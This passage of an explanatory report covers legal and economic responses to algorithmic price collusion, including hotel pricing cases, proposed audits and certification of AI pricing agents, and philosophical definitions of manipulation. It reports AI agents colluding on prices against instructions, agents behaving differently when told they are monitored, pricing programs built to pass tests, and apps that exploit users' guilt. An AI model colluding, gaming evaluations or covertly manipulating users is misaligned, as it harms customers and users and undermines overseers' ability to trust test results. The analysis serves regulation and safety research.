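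Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm. Several hotels might hire the same firm, learn that gamblers like to sleep late, and all begin charging for a later check-out. Their prices might rise, but each hotel would still want to win customers from the others. On this view, a hotel could lawfully choose GuestRev even if it knew its competitors used it, because imitating competitors does not amount to an agreement with them.

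The comparison works only if the supplier keeps each client's data confidential. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and Bea noted that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared such data among the hotels. He also left open whether a hotel restrains trade by letting a third party make binding pricing decisions for it, and added that hotels could still be liable if they had all agreed to follow nonbinding recommendations.

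The decision is final. The full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al.*, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in April 2026.

### Atlantic City: the alleged pool of private data

On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, reached the opposite result in a case about Cendyn's software and casino-hotels in Atlantic City. It reversed the dismissal of the guests' complaint. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so what follows is the guests' account, which no court has yet tested.

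According to the guests, each hotel continuously sent its current, nonpublic prices and occupancy to Cendyn's Rainmaker platform, which includes GuestRev. The software processed this information with the same kind of data from competing hotels and produced "optimal" rates several times a day. It loaded these rates automatically into each hotel's booking system. The hotels accepted them 90% of the time.

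Hotels could override a recommendation, and both sides agree that they kept the final say. But the guests allege that staff needed special permission to override, that Cendyn reserved overrides for times of "need and extreme circumstances", and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it used them. They also quote a former Cendyn executive who urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.

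The Third Circuit found parallel conduct in the hotels' use of the software over the same period and in their price movements. The guests alleged that between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more. The hotels had adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2018, but the court did not think this mattered much, because the guests did not claim that the conspiracy began when each hotel signed up, and software that learns from data might become useful for collusion only after enough competitors have joined.

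The court's plus factors included years of financial trouble as a motive and the exchange of private data as evidence of a common plan. The court gave particular weight to how casino-hotels make money. A cheap room brings in a guest who may gamble, so a casino-hotel has more reason than an ordinary hotel to fill its rooms. The judges wrote that if occupancy was falling and none of the hotels cut prices, collusion was a natural inference, and they could "think of no other explanation".

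This is the weakest step in the opinion. A hotel that expects its rivals to match a discount within hours may gain few extra guests by offering one, even if every guest gambles. The court acknowledged that sellers in concentrated markets may avoid price cuts for this reason, but thought the casino revenue made this case different. That revenue does make discounts more attractive, but they may still have been unprofitable once rivals responded.

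The allegations about data provide better support. The guests say every hotel knew that the recommendations drew on everyone's private information and that the others knew this too. Each could therefore follow a high recommendation with some confidence that its rivals would not undercut it. That is much closer to a commitment than two owners watching each other's signs.

The hotels replied that nobody can fix prices while remaining free to change them. The court answered by citing an older Supreme Court ruling that prices are fixed when competitors agree on them, even if they don't always keep to the agreement. The guests also didn't have to explain how the algorithm worked, since they could not examine proprietary software before discovery.

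The judges said they were drawing no conclusions about how the software really works, and that using a pricing algorithm is not wrong in itself. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group supporting the hotels, had asked whether petrol stations would be conspiring if they used the same spreadsheet formula. The court distinguished a shared formula from a hub that gathers competitors' secrets and sends back prices based on them. It borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the FTC. If "a guy named Bob" may not collect everyone's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

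The Third Circuit has reworded an antitrust opinion after the Justice Department objected to its language, but probably not its Atlantic City ruling. The summary of Law360's *DOJ Eyes Per Se Rule In Fragrance Antitrust Suit* mentions the revision but doesn't name the case. The description fits *Winn-Dixie v. Eastern Mushroom*, which involved a mushroom growers' cooperative. The department supported rehearing in that case in November 2023, and the Third Circuit then withdrew its August 2023 opinion and issued an amended one. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels*, a summary of the Atlantic City ruling from September 2026, mentions no amendment.

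### Whether the two courts disagree

Lawyers disagree about how far the rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, call them arguably a circuit split, a conflict between appeals courts that the Supreme Court sometimes resolves. They note that the cases involved the same supplier and industry but had opposite outcomes. Arnold & Porter, in *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), considers the decisions largely reconcilable because the guests in the two cases made different claims and alleged different facts.

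| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | The separate licences together raised prices | The hotels agreed among themselves through the software |
| Private data | Each hotel supplied its own; no allegation that Cendyn used it to advise rivals | Cendyn allegedly combined competitors' data to recommend prices |
| Acceptance | Cendyn advertised a 90% rate | The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of recommendations |
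| Overrides | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn allegedly discouraged and scored overrides |
| Outcome | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

Arnold & Porter have the better argument on the legal rule. The Ninth Circuit assumed no agreement between the hotels because the guests had given up trying to prove one. The Third Circuit asked whether the guests had plausibly alleged such an agreement. Both courts treated sharing confidential data as important, and neither held that buying the same software is enough.

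The Las Vegas guests had also cited an acceptance rate of 90%, so the rate explains less of the difference than it might seem to. Their figure, though, came from Cendyn's marketing and did not measure those particular hotels. The Atlantic City guests added an account of how Cendyn discouraged overrides and, most importantly, the claim that it pooled the data.

Bea and the Third Circuit still differ in attitude. The Las Vegas guests argued that the software had led hotels to switch from filling rooms to charging more for fewer of them. Bea replied that a firm is entitled to maximise profit, whereas the Third Circuit saw a similar change in Atlantic City as a sign of collusion. The statements do not contradict each other, because Bea was not weighing evidence of an agreement between the hotels, but a trial judge could easily draw different lessons from them.

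The Third Circuit also read the complaint more generously than the trial judge had. Kully and Kadoura note that the trial judge thought the guests had gone to "rather extraordinary lengths" to imply that the hotels' data was pooled without ever saying so. The appeals court found that allegation in the statement that the software processed each hotel's data "along with" its competitors'. Kully and Kadoura attribute this reading partly to the court's general suspicion of pricing algorithms, which rested in part on observations that were not in the complaint. If other courts share that suspicion, more cases will reach discovery without any change in the definition of agreement.

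Discovery into Cendyn's code and records could settle whether it used one hotel's private data to advise another. If it never did, the main reason for distinguishing the Atlantic City case from the Las Vegas case disappears. Goerlich and colleagues note that the Supreme Court generally prefers to take cases after the facts are developed, which is one reason it might decline to hear this one now.

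### New laws in California and New York

Two states have changed the rules by statute. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data, whether public or private, to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was largely illegal already.

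It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm from coercing someone else to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. This rule does not require an agreement between competitors. A supplier that punished clients for overriding its recommendations might violate the rule even if the clients had never heard of one another. Courts will have to decide how much pressure amounts to coercion.

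AB 325 also makes it easier for plaintiffs to begin a case. A complaint under the Cartwright Act must still make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to exclude the possibility that each firm acted independently. In a case like Atlantic City, guests suing under California law would not have to rule out in their complaint that each hotel kept its rates up because it feared a price war. They would still have to prove an agreement later. The change therefore helps plaintiffs obtain the software and documents they need, but does not change the definition of agreement.

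New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further on liability. Software performs what the law calls a coordinating function if it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents based on such recommendations. The ban applies whether the data are public or private.

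A plaintiff who proves that the software was used in this way does not have to prove the meeting of minds that would otherwise be required. The defendant's state of mind can also fall short of a conscious commitment to a common scheme. A landlord might know that a program's recommendations probably draw on her competitors' rents and decide not to ask. She has made no promise to anyone and may never have thought about fixing prices, but she has consciously disregarded a risk, and that could be enough under New York's rule.

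### Separate systems that learn by themselves

No court has yet ruled on unilateral parallel algorithmic behaviour, in which each firm separately runs its own pricing system and the systems learn to keep prices high. For example, two hotels might buy learning systems from different suppliers. Each system would use its own hotel's bookings and the prices publicly available online. After some months, both hotels might charge rates above the competitive level, and each might respond to the other's discount by cutting its own price for a week.

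Guests who sued under Section 1 could allege parallel prices and perhaps a missed opportunity to discount, but they could not point to a hub, pooled data or a message. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Las Vegas case would protect the hotels. The Third Circuit's reasoning in the Atlantic City case would help the guests little, since it relied on what each hotel knew about the others' participation. AB 325's special rules would not apply either, because two separate systems are not a common algorithm. If the buildings were apartments, New York's law might cover a system that collected advertised rents from several landlords, but that reading is untested.

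Under EU and UK law, the guests would need to show some direct or indirect contact. They could argue that a price is a message when one machine posts it and another is certain to read it. *Wood Pulp* is an obstacle to that argument because it accepted that sellers may publish prices their customers need. *Suiker Unie* is another because it lets firms adapt to what they observe.

The argument would be stronger if a system posted prices that were useless to customers. In the early 1990s, the Justice Department accused several US airlines of using a shared fare database to negotiate through fares announced for future dates, which they could withdraw before anyone bought a ticket. The airlines settled. If a hotel's system learned to raise its price for a few minutes at three in the morning, and a rival's system learned to respond, the changes would look more like communication than attempts to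 sell rooms. Even then, a court would have to decide whether the hotel had communicated anything, since nobody there chose the signal. The answer depends on when the law treats a system's conduct as its owner's.

Finding out what the system does would not necessarily make its owner liable. Suppose a hotel manager reads the logs, sees that the software punishes discounts, and leaves it running because profits are good. She now knows why prices are high and wants them to stay that way. But she has made no commitment to the other hotel and had no contact with it, so US law would treat her like the station owners on Martha's Vineyard.

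## Proposals for liability without an agreement

A hotel manager who knowingly leaves collusive software running is not liable under US price-fixing law because she has made no agreement with her rival. Lawyers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether the lack of an agreement should protect her. The dispute began with Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and Richard Posner, a law professor who became a federal judge.

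### Turner, Posner and Kaplow

Turner argued in 1962 that courts have no workable remedy for tacit collusion. A court that ordered a petrol station to ignore the price across the road would be ordering it to act irrationally. If the court instead ordered it to charge a reasonable price, the court would have to work out what that price was, and would become a price regulator.

Turner's argument did not depend on a narrow meaning of "agreement". *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing* (Kaplow, 2011) notes that he was willing to call interdependent pricing an agreement but did not think it should be unlawful. The Supreme Court still cited him in *Twombly* for the proposition that such pricing is not a conspiracy.

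Posner replied in 1969 that having few sellers does not automatically lead to high prices. Each seller chooses to keep its price high because it expects the others to do the same, and a large enough penalty could change that choice. According to *Solving the Oligopoly Problem*, an article on Turner's ideas, Posner wanted courts to use economic evidence to detect tacit collusion and then apply the ordinary penalties for price-fixing.

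Bunda (2006) observes in *Monsanto, Matsushita, and "Conscious Parallelism"* that the courts largely accepted Turner's view. Posner himself applied the narrower rule as a judge. In 2015 he wrote the appeals opinion that rejected customers' claim that mobile phone companies had fixed the price of text messages, because the customers could not show an agreement.

Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, has developed Posner's approach in detail. He would ask directly whether firms have coordinated to raise prices, whatever means they used. He answers Turner by arguing that the law can deter rational conduct by penalizing it. Dumping toxic waste, for example, is also rational for a company that expects no penalty, and the law deters it by imposing one.

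In the earlier petrol station example, each owner earned $85 a day more by keeping the price up, or about $31,000 a year. If the authorities caught one pair in four, a fine of more than $124,000 per station for each year of high prices would make coordination unprofitable. To find these cases, they could look for sudden price collapses that resemble price wars, or check a firm's records to see whether its costs had risen before its prices did.

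Kaplow also argues that looking for communication leads courts to the wrong cases. Two gas stations facing each other can coordinate without talking, while ten spread across a town would probably need to meet. Evidence that a market makes coordination easy can therefore help the defendants, because it suggests they had no need to communicate. Yet coordination is most likely to do harm in these markets.

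The main difficulty with this approach is the risk of punishing innocent firms. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of two firms whose prices regularly rise together. One may be inviting the other to collude, or both may face the same increase in costs. If courts often confuse the two, firms will hesitate to raise prices even when they have good reason to. Kaplow accepts that this risk should be central to the design of any rule and that the evidence about it is incomplete. The deterrence rationale is an answer to Turner's point about irrationality, but a station owner still would not know in advance which price is safe.

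### Whether software weakens Turner's objection

Harrington thinks software removes the main reason for the courts' caution. Judges focus on communication because they cannot see a manager's strategy. When a program sets prices, an investigator can in principle observe the strategy by reading the code, or by giving the program different market conditions and recording its prices. A court could also order a firm to change its program and then check the result, which it cannot do with a manager's expectations.

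This helps more with proof than with deciding what to prohibit. Dorner separates costly punishment from ordinary competitive responses. A gas station that matches a rival's one-cent price cut is probably trying to keep its customers. If it responds by selling below cost for a week, it gives up profit now, which makes sense only as a way to influence its rival.

Dorner considers costly punishment much stronger evidence of collusion, but notes that ordinary price matching can sometimes keep prices high too. The two stations at the junction only matched each other's prices, so a rule against costly punishment would not apply to them. A rule against matching would, but it would also prohibit a normal part of competition.

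### Banning programs that punish price cuts

Harrington proposes a ban on pricing programs that keep prices high through rewards and punishments. The ban would apply per se, so a firm using such a program would be liable even if nobody there had intended or agreed to anything. He illustrates the idea with a market in which two firms each choose between a low price and a high one. The firms' profits mirror each other, and one firm's profits in each period are as follows:

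| | Rival prices low | Rival prices high |
|---|---|---|
| Firm prices low | 2 | 6 |
| Firm prices high | 1 | 4 |

In any single period, a firm earns more by pricing low, whatever its rival does, so competing firms both price low and earn 2 each. If both price high, each earns 4. If each firm's program responds to a price cut with two periods of low prices, a firm that cuts its price gains 2 immediately but loses 4 afterwards, so both firms will keep their prices high unless they give little weight to future profit.

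An examiner would test for this by holding costs and demand constant, changing only the rival's last price, and seeing what the program did next. In this simple market, Harrington would prohibit any program whose price depends on the rival's past prices. He does not recommend that rule for real markets, where a firm may need to know rivals' prices to estimate its own demand.

He proposes to find a better rule by experiment. Researchers would run many learning programs in simulated markets and look for features that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. They would then forbid those features, run the simulations again and see whether prices fell.

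The ban would work best if collusive features are separate from useful ones, and Harrington is cautiously optimistic that they are. Firms use pricing software to learn about demand, react quickly to changing conditions and charge different customers different prices, none of which requires punishing a rival. With a clear test, managers could check their own programs regularly and know whether they were complying with the law.

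Harrington judges a possible rule by its likelihood ratio, the chance that it flags a collusive program divided by the chance that it flags a competitive one. A rule that flags 80% of collusive programs and 10% of competitive ones has a ratio of 8. If 50 out of 1,000 programs are collusive, that rule flags 40 collusive programs and 95 competitive ones. A fairly accurate rule could therefore flag more competitive programs than collusive ones if collusion is rare, and nobody yet knows how common it is.

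In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) raise the more basic problem that a real pricing program may take in many changing inputs, and an examiner can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations. A firm could hide the prohibited behaviour in the combinations left untested, much as Volkswagen concealed its cars' true emissions from regulators.

Harrington accepts that reading the code reveals little about a neural network, and that a program may have changed since the period under investigation. He suggests that an examiner could test the program by varying only the rivals' prices, across a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. That would make testing more manageable, but it would not stop a firm from designing its program to pass.

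### Auditing a seller's prices for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose examining a seller's sales data instead of its pricing program. They measure regret, which is the extra profit the seller could have made by charging different prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same.

If both firms in the table above price high, each earns 4 but would have earned 6 by pricing low, so each has a regret of 2 per period. If both price low, neither could have done better by pricing high, so regret is zero. The calculation leaves out retaliation, so a seller that keeps its price high to avoid a price war has high regret even if the decision was sensible.

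The audit uses a version called calibrated regret:

calibrated regret = the highest value, over all replacement rules s, of (1/T) × Σ [profit at s(p) − profit at p]

Here T is the number of periods, p is the price charged in each period, and the sum runs over all periods. A replacement rule, s, assigns one substitute to each price the seller used, for example $180 whenever the seller charged $200.

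Suppose a hotel charges $200 on the five weekdays and $100 on the two weekend days. Given its rivals' prices, it would have sold the following numbers of rooms.

| Price | Rooms sold each weekday | Rooms sold each weekend day |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50 | 5 |
| $180 | 60 | 10 |
| $100 | 80 | 60 |

We first assume that filling a room costs the hotel nothing. The hotel earned $10,000 each weekday and $6,000 each weekend day, or $62,000 over the week. If it had charged $180 instead of $200 on weekdays, it would have earned $10,800 a day. On weekend days, neither of the other prices would have earned more than $100 did. The hotel therefore missed out on $4,000 over the week, so its calibrated regret is the daily average of about $571.

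A weaker measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price. Here that price is $180, which would have earned only $57,600 over the week. The hotel would pass this test because it lowers its price at weekends, even though it charges too much on weekdays. Another reason to reject the measure is that a competitor can manipulate some programs that satisfy it into charging supracompetitive prices (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*).

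A regulator may not know the hotel's costs, so it would calculate regret for every plausible cost and use the lowest result. If filling a room costs $40, switching from $200 to $180 gains only $400 each weekday, and regret falls to about $286 a day. If filling a room costs $80, regret disappears. The hotel would probably fail if the regulator considered costs of $20 to $40 plausible, and would pass if the range went up to $80.

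The auditor also needs to know how many rooms the hotel would have sold at prices it did not charge. In the original proposal, the program occasionally tries other prices at random and records the results. Hartline, Long and Zhang show that firms can add this step to any program that already prices well, with little loss of profit. In the 2025 version, the program no longer has to try every price, and the auditor uses the highest regret consistent with the data.

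The audit has practical advantages over Harrington's test. It does not require the source code, and a seller can pass it whatever its rivals do. A seller can also pass while responding to shared information, such as higher demand for business hotels during the week. But Hartline, Long and Zhang acknowledge that a seller could escape detection by acting as if its costs were higher than they are, or by ignoring information that would lead it to charge less.

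The audit would also prohibit conduct that is now lawful. Both petrol stations would fail it for not undercutting each other, although their owners were right to expect retaliation. The audit therefore amounts to ordering firms to choose the best price without considering how rivals will react, an order Turner thought no court could sensibly give.

Software makes that order enforceable, because computer scientists already have learning algorithms that follow it. This weakens Turner's objection, but lawmakers would still have to explain why a station with pricing software must compete in this way when an owner who changes the sign by hand does not have to.

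### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) presents a problem for both proposals. It proves that prices can stay close to the monopoly level even if neither seller threatens the other and both try to increase their own revenue.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two sellers with no costs compete for buyers who will pay up to $10 and always choose the cheaper offer. The first seller installs a no-regret program, whose regret shrinks towards zero as it learns. The second seller then charges $4 or $10 at random, with equal probability, and never reacts to anything.

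The first seller's program can charge just under $4 and sell in every period, or charge just under $10 and sell in half of them. The higher price earns about $5 a period and the lower one about $4, so the program learns to charge just under $10. The second seller makes the sale whenever it charges $4 and earns an average of $2 a period. Buyers pay about $7 on average, although competition would normally push the price close to zero.

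Harrington's ban would miss this case because neither seller punishes the other. The regret audit would catch only the second seller, which often charged $4 when it could have charged almost $10 and still undercut its rival. The second seller had a good reason not to charge more, since the first seller's program would soon have learned to undercut the new price. The first seller would pass the audit because it could not have done better against the prices it faced, yet it earned more than twice as much as the second.

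An audit would therefore need to cover every important seller in a market. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite earlier results showing that if both of two sellers have vanishing calibrated regret, average prices become competitive. Their own model has only two sellers and a fixed total demand, so it shows that high prices without threats are possible but not how common they are. In their numerical results, the price was at least about 74% of the monopoly price, though they could prove only much lower levels.

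### Certification before use

Another option is to test pricing agents before firms use them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), the position paper that tested whether DeepSeek agents obey instructions not to collude, recommends requiring such tests for AI agents that reason in writing before they act.

Examiners would place an agent in simulated markets with copies of itself and with other programs, some known to collude and some known to compete. They would judge it by its prices and profits and ignore its stated reasons. To pass, it would have to price close to the competitive level. An agent that set its prices so high that it made no extra profit would still fail. The examiners would keep the test markets secret and change them often. A certificate would cover one set of instructions and lapse if the firm altered them or retrained the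 agent.

Certification is attractive because other evidence about these agents is poor. A firm's instructions may be innocent, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its prices. Testing in advance also avoids a dispute after customers have paid over whether high prices came from collusion or from the structure of the market. Firms could probably meet the standard, because the researchers' method of adjusting a model's internal activations to push it towards competitive prices also worked with three agents and with a different family of models.

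Critics could say that this holds software to a stricter standard than people. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it difficult and courts find it hard to verify, and that AI agents change this. The reply is persuasive for markets in which people would struggle to coordinate, but weaker for markets such as two petrol stations, whose owners can keep prices high without software.

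An agent may also behave differently in a test than in use. When the researchers told agents that their behaviour would be monitored, the average profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.28, although the margins of error overlap. The researchers suggest examining a model's internal activations for signs that it treats the situation as a test, but they have not designed a full certification procedure.

It is also unclear how well simulated markets predict real ones. The position paper argues that simple simulations probably understate the risk, because real markets have stable competitors and predictable seasons that make coordination easier. But Keppo and colleagues found that differences in sellers' patience, data and software sharply reduced coordination, so a test with similar agents could instead overstate the risk. A certificate also covers only one agent, while prices depend in part on the programs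 its rivals install later.

### Section 5 and Amazon's Project Nessie

Harrington's ban, the regret audit and certification have not become law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. The FTC, however, can already act where there is no agreement, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition". The agency has used Section 5 against companies that invited a rival to collude, even without evidence that the rival had accepted. Harrington suggests that a program that sustains high prices through punishment could also count as an unfair method.

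A 1984 appeals ruling, usually known as *Ethyl*, limits this power. The FTC had challenged practices that four makers of a petrol additive had each adopted separately, such as announcing price increases well in advance and promising customers the lowest price offered to anyone. It argued that these practices made it easier to keep prices high.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, overturned the FTC's order. It held that without an agreement, the agency must show some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. A company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so most national companies could bring their challenge there.

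*Ethyl* would protect many firms whose software learns to collude by itself. A hotel that buys a pricing system to save staff time and respond to changes in demand has a legitimate reason for using it and no anticompetitive purpose. But if the manager keeps using the system knowing that it punishes discounts, the FTC could argue that she had an anticompetitive purpose, so Section 5 might reach her even though Section 1 does not.

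The FTC is pursuing a claim of this kind against Amazon. In a lawsuit filed in September 2023, it alleges that an Amazon algorithm called Project Nessie predicted which Amazon price increases other online shops would follow. Amazon allegedly made those increases, kept its prices high after the others followed, and took more than $1 billion from shoppers as a result. Amazon says that the project was meant to stop its price-matching from producing unsustainably low prices, and that it abandoned the project years ago. In September 2024 the trial judge allowed the FTC's claims to proceed, and the court later scheduled a trial for February 2027.

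*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* treats the FTC's action against Amazon as a sign of growing legal support for regulating pricing agents. If the FTC wins, the case would show that a company can be liable for using software to get its rivals to raise their prices, even without an agreement between them. But the FTC alleges that Amazon designed the software, Nessie, to do this, so the case will probably not settle whether a company is liable when nobody chose the strategy.

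### Negligence

A negligence rule would make a firm liable for failing to take reasonable care to stop its software from coordinating with rivals. Mexico has reportedly considered this approach. EU law already allows fines for negligent infringements of competition law, but the European Commission must first prove an infringement, such as a concerted practice.

Under a broader rule, reasonable care might include testing a program against copies of itself, checking how it responds to a rival's price cut, and investigating when margins rise without an obvious cause. A large software supplier could do much more of this than a small shop, and courts can take that into account under a negligence standard. Such a standard would also remove a firm's incentive to stay ignorant of what its software does, since failing to check could itself be negligent.

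The rule would be hard to fit into present competition law, however. Two managers may lawfully keep prices high on purpose by anticipating each other's reactions, so it would be strange to hold a firm liable for carelessly allowing its software to do the same. Lawmakers would first have to make the result unlawful, at least when software produces it, and would then face Kaplow's problem of distinguishing coordinated prices from competitive ones.

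Causation would also be difficult to prove. High prices might result from how two programs interact, even if each would have priced competitively against a different rival. If one firm had tested its program carefully and the other had not, a court would have to decide whether the careless firm should pay for the entire overcharge.

### Market investigations

Some authorities can change how a market works without finding that anyone broke the law. This power could be especially useful in Europe, where *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) finds that Article 101 leaves a gap when self-learning systems coordinate prices without human input. In the UK, the CMA can open a market investigation if it reasonably suspects that features of a market are harming competition. If it confirms the harm, it can order firms to change their conduct or sell parts of their business.

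The Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, used this power against tacit coordination in the British cement industry. In 2014 it concluded that market conditions helped the three largest producers coordinate. It ordered one of them to sell a cement plant so that a new competitor could enter, stopped suppliers from sending the same price announcement to all their customers, and delayed the publication of industry data. It did not have to prove an agreement and imposed no fines.

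Germany introduced a similar power in November 2023. After a sector inquiry, its competition authority can order remedies, including the sale of assets as a last resort, for a serious and lasting failure of competition.

These powers avoid Turner's objection because an authority can change the conditions that make coordination easy without telling a firm to ignore its rivals. For example, it might limit how often sellers change their prices, since price cuts are more attractive when rivals take longer to respond. But even a day's delay was not enough to make undercutting profitable for the two petrol stations, so an authority might have to combine such a rule with others, such as limits on the data available to pricing software.

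Market investigations do not compensate customers who have already overpaid, and they give firms little reason to prevent harm before an authority intervenes. A British investigation can also take up to two years, during which a pricing program may change many times. Even so, of these approaches, only market investigations already let an authority act against learned coordination without proving an agreement, a bad purpose or carelessness.

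## Manipulation, defined with and without intent

Economists can compare a price with the competitive level, but there is no similar benchmark for influence on a person's choices. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, especially about whether it requires intent. If it does, an app that learned by itself to keep lonely users online may not have manipulated anyone, even if some of those users were harmed.

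### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She might point out that customers shop later in summer, so longer hours would bring in more commission, or she might offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she openly gives her team reasons or incentives that they can weigh and reject. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home on time, she coerces them by leaving only one acceptable option, but they still understand their situation and decide to comply.

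If the manager has no power to fire anyone, her threat is also deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one tool of manipulation among several. Someone can also manipulate a partner during an argument without saying anything false, for example by casually mentioning an unrelated matter that the partner still feels guilty about, to wear down their resistance.

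A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without forbidding any option or significantly changing what it costs. For example, a cafeteria might put salad at the front because people tend to reach for what is closest. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. By that standard, a nutrition label is not manipulative, because it is in plain view and does not exploit such a weakness.

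### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making, usually by exploiting a weakness. In their example, a woman loves martinis but knows she should not drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her and she gives in, they have tempted her but not manipulated her, because she knows what they are doing. Suppose other friends hear she is going out drinking and, knowing that she worries about her weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol. She decides not to drink, unaware that her friends meant to influence her. They have manipulated her, even though she agrees with the result and the articles are true.

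On this account, the manipulator must also intend to hide the influence. People know that they don't notice many of the causes of their behaviour, but they do not expect someone to be secretly steering them. Software that produces a hidden influence by accident would therefore not be manipulating anyone.

Because intentions and effects are hard to prove, Susser and colleagues mostly discuss "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This resembles negligence, which also depends on what someone should have foreseen. But if manipulation by definition involves intentional hiding, a practice that nobody meant to hide might still not qualify. Some AI researchers leave intent out of their definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests a way of warning chatbot users, defines AI manipulation as a system covertly steering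 a user towards an objective that the user cannot see.

Guilt trips and nagging are a problem for any definition that requires manipulation to be hidden, because people usually notice them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) notes that people commonly count both as manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who recognises a guilt trip and gives in has either been coerced or acted on a bad reason.

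The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), objects that this makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If a car salesman plays on a customer's pride and the customer sees through it, then on this view the salesman has not manipulated him, even though the salesman behaved the same way he would have with a less observant customer. Susser and colleagues could call this a failed attempt, but that answer does not cover a guilt trip that works even though the victim sees through it.

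### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulating someone to adjusting their psychological levers, which are belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. For Noggle, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

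For example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than it deserves. He tells no lies and she can see that he is sulking, but he is manipulating her because he is trying to make her sympathy distort her decision.

Noggle holds that manipulation requires intent, judged by the manipulator's own view of the ideal. If Hansel sincerely believed that his wishes mattered more than Gretel's, he would be selfish but not manipulative. Noggle compares this to lying, since a person who sincerely says something false is mistaken but has not lied. He also argues that prohibiting manipulation makes little sense if people cannot tell when they are doing it.

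On this view, an advertiser who plays on people's emotions but sincerely believes in the product does not manipulate them. Noggle accepts this awkward result, and adds that such advertising may be wrong for other reasons. He also grants that an outsider can rarely establish what someone intended, and suggests that this partly explains why the law prohibits fraud and perjury but little other manipulation.

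### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by a lack of concern instead of an intent to mislead. In his definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether that method shows the person any reasons to do so. One of his examples is a meditation app that sends reminders. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users why a break would do them good, but they are manipulative if the designers would have sent them regardless because they increase use.

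A manipulator in this sense must intend to influence someone, but need not intend to hide anything, mislead anyone or do harm. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls this negligence and argues that it explains how people can manipulate unintentionally. In the later *Rethinking Manipulation*, he prefers "indifference" because "carelessness" suggests someone lazy, whereas many manipulators plan carefully.

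Klenk's test for negligence concerns only why someone chose a method of influence, so a company could be negligent in his sense without harming anyone. Legal negligence instead concerns whether someone took care to avoid foreseeable harm.

The definition is also very broad. Many sellers do not care whether their methods show buyers a reason to buy, so much ordinary commerce would count as manipulative. Klenk accepts this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. Parents often influence small children without explaining why, and he suspects that this is usually permissible. A law that used his definition would therefore need a further condition, such as harm.

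Klenk has since gone further, arguing in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a post on a Cardiff University blog, that an influence need only be non-accidental. A video site's recommender exists to maximise engagement, and that function explains its influence on viewers, although the system does not literally want them to keep watching.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

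In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out to describe manipulation that no designer intended. They identify four dimensions that a definition might include and discuss how to measure each, but do not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect, and from those things to its reward. In the study app example, the path from a sad goodbye to a higher score runs through the user's guilt, so the app has an incentive to cause guilt.

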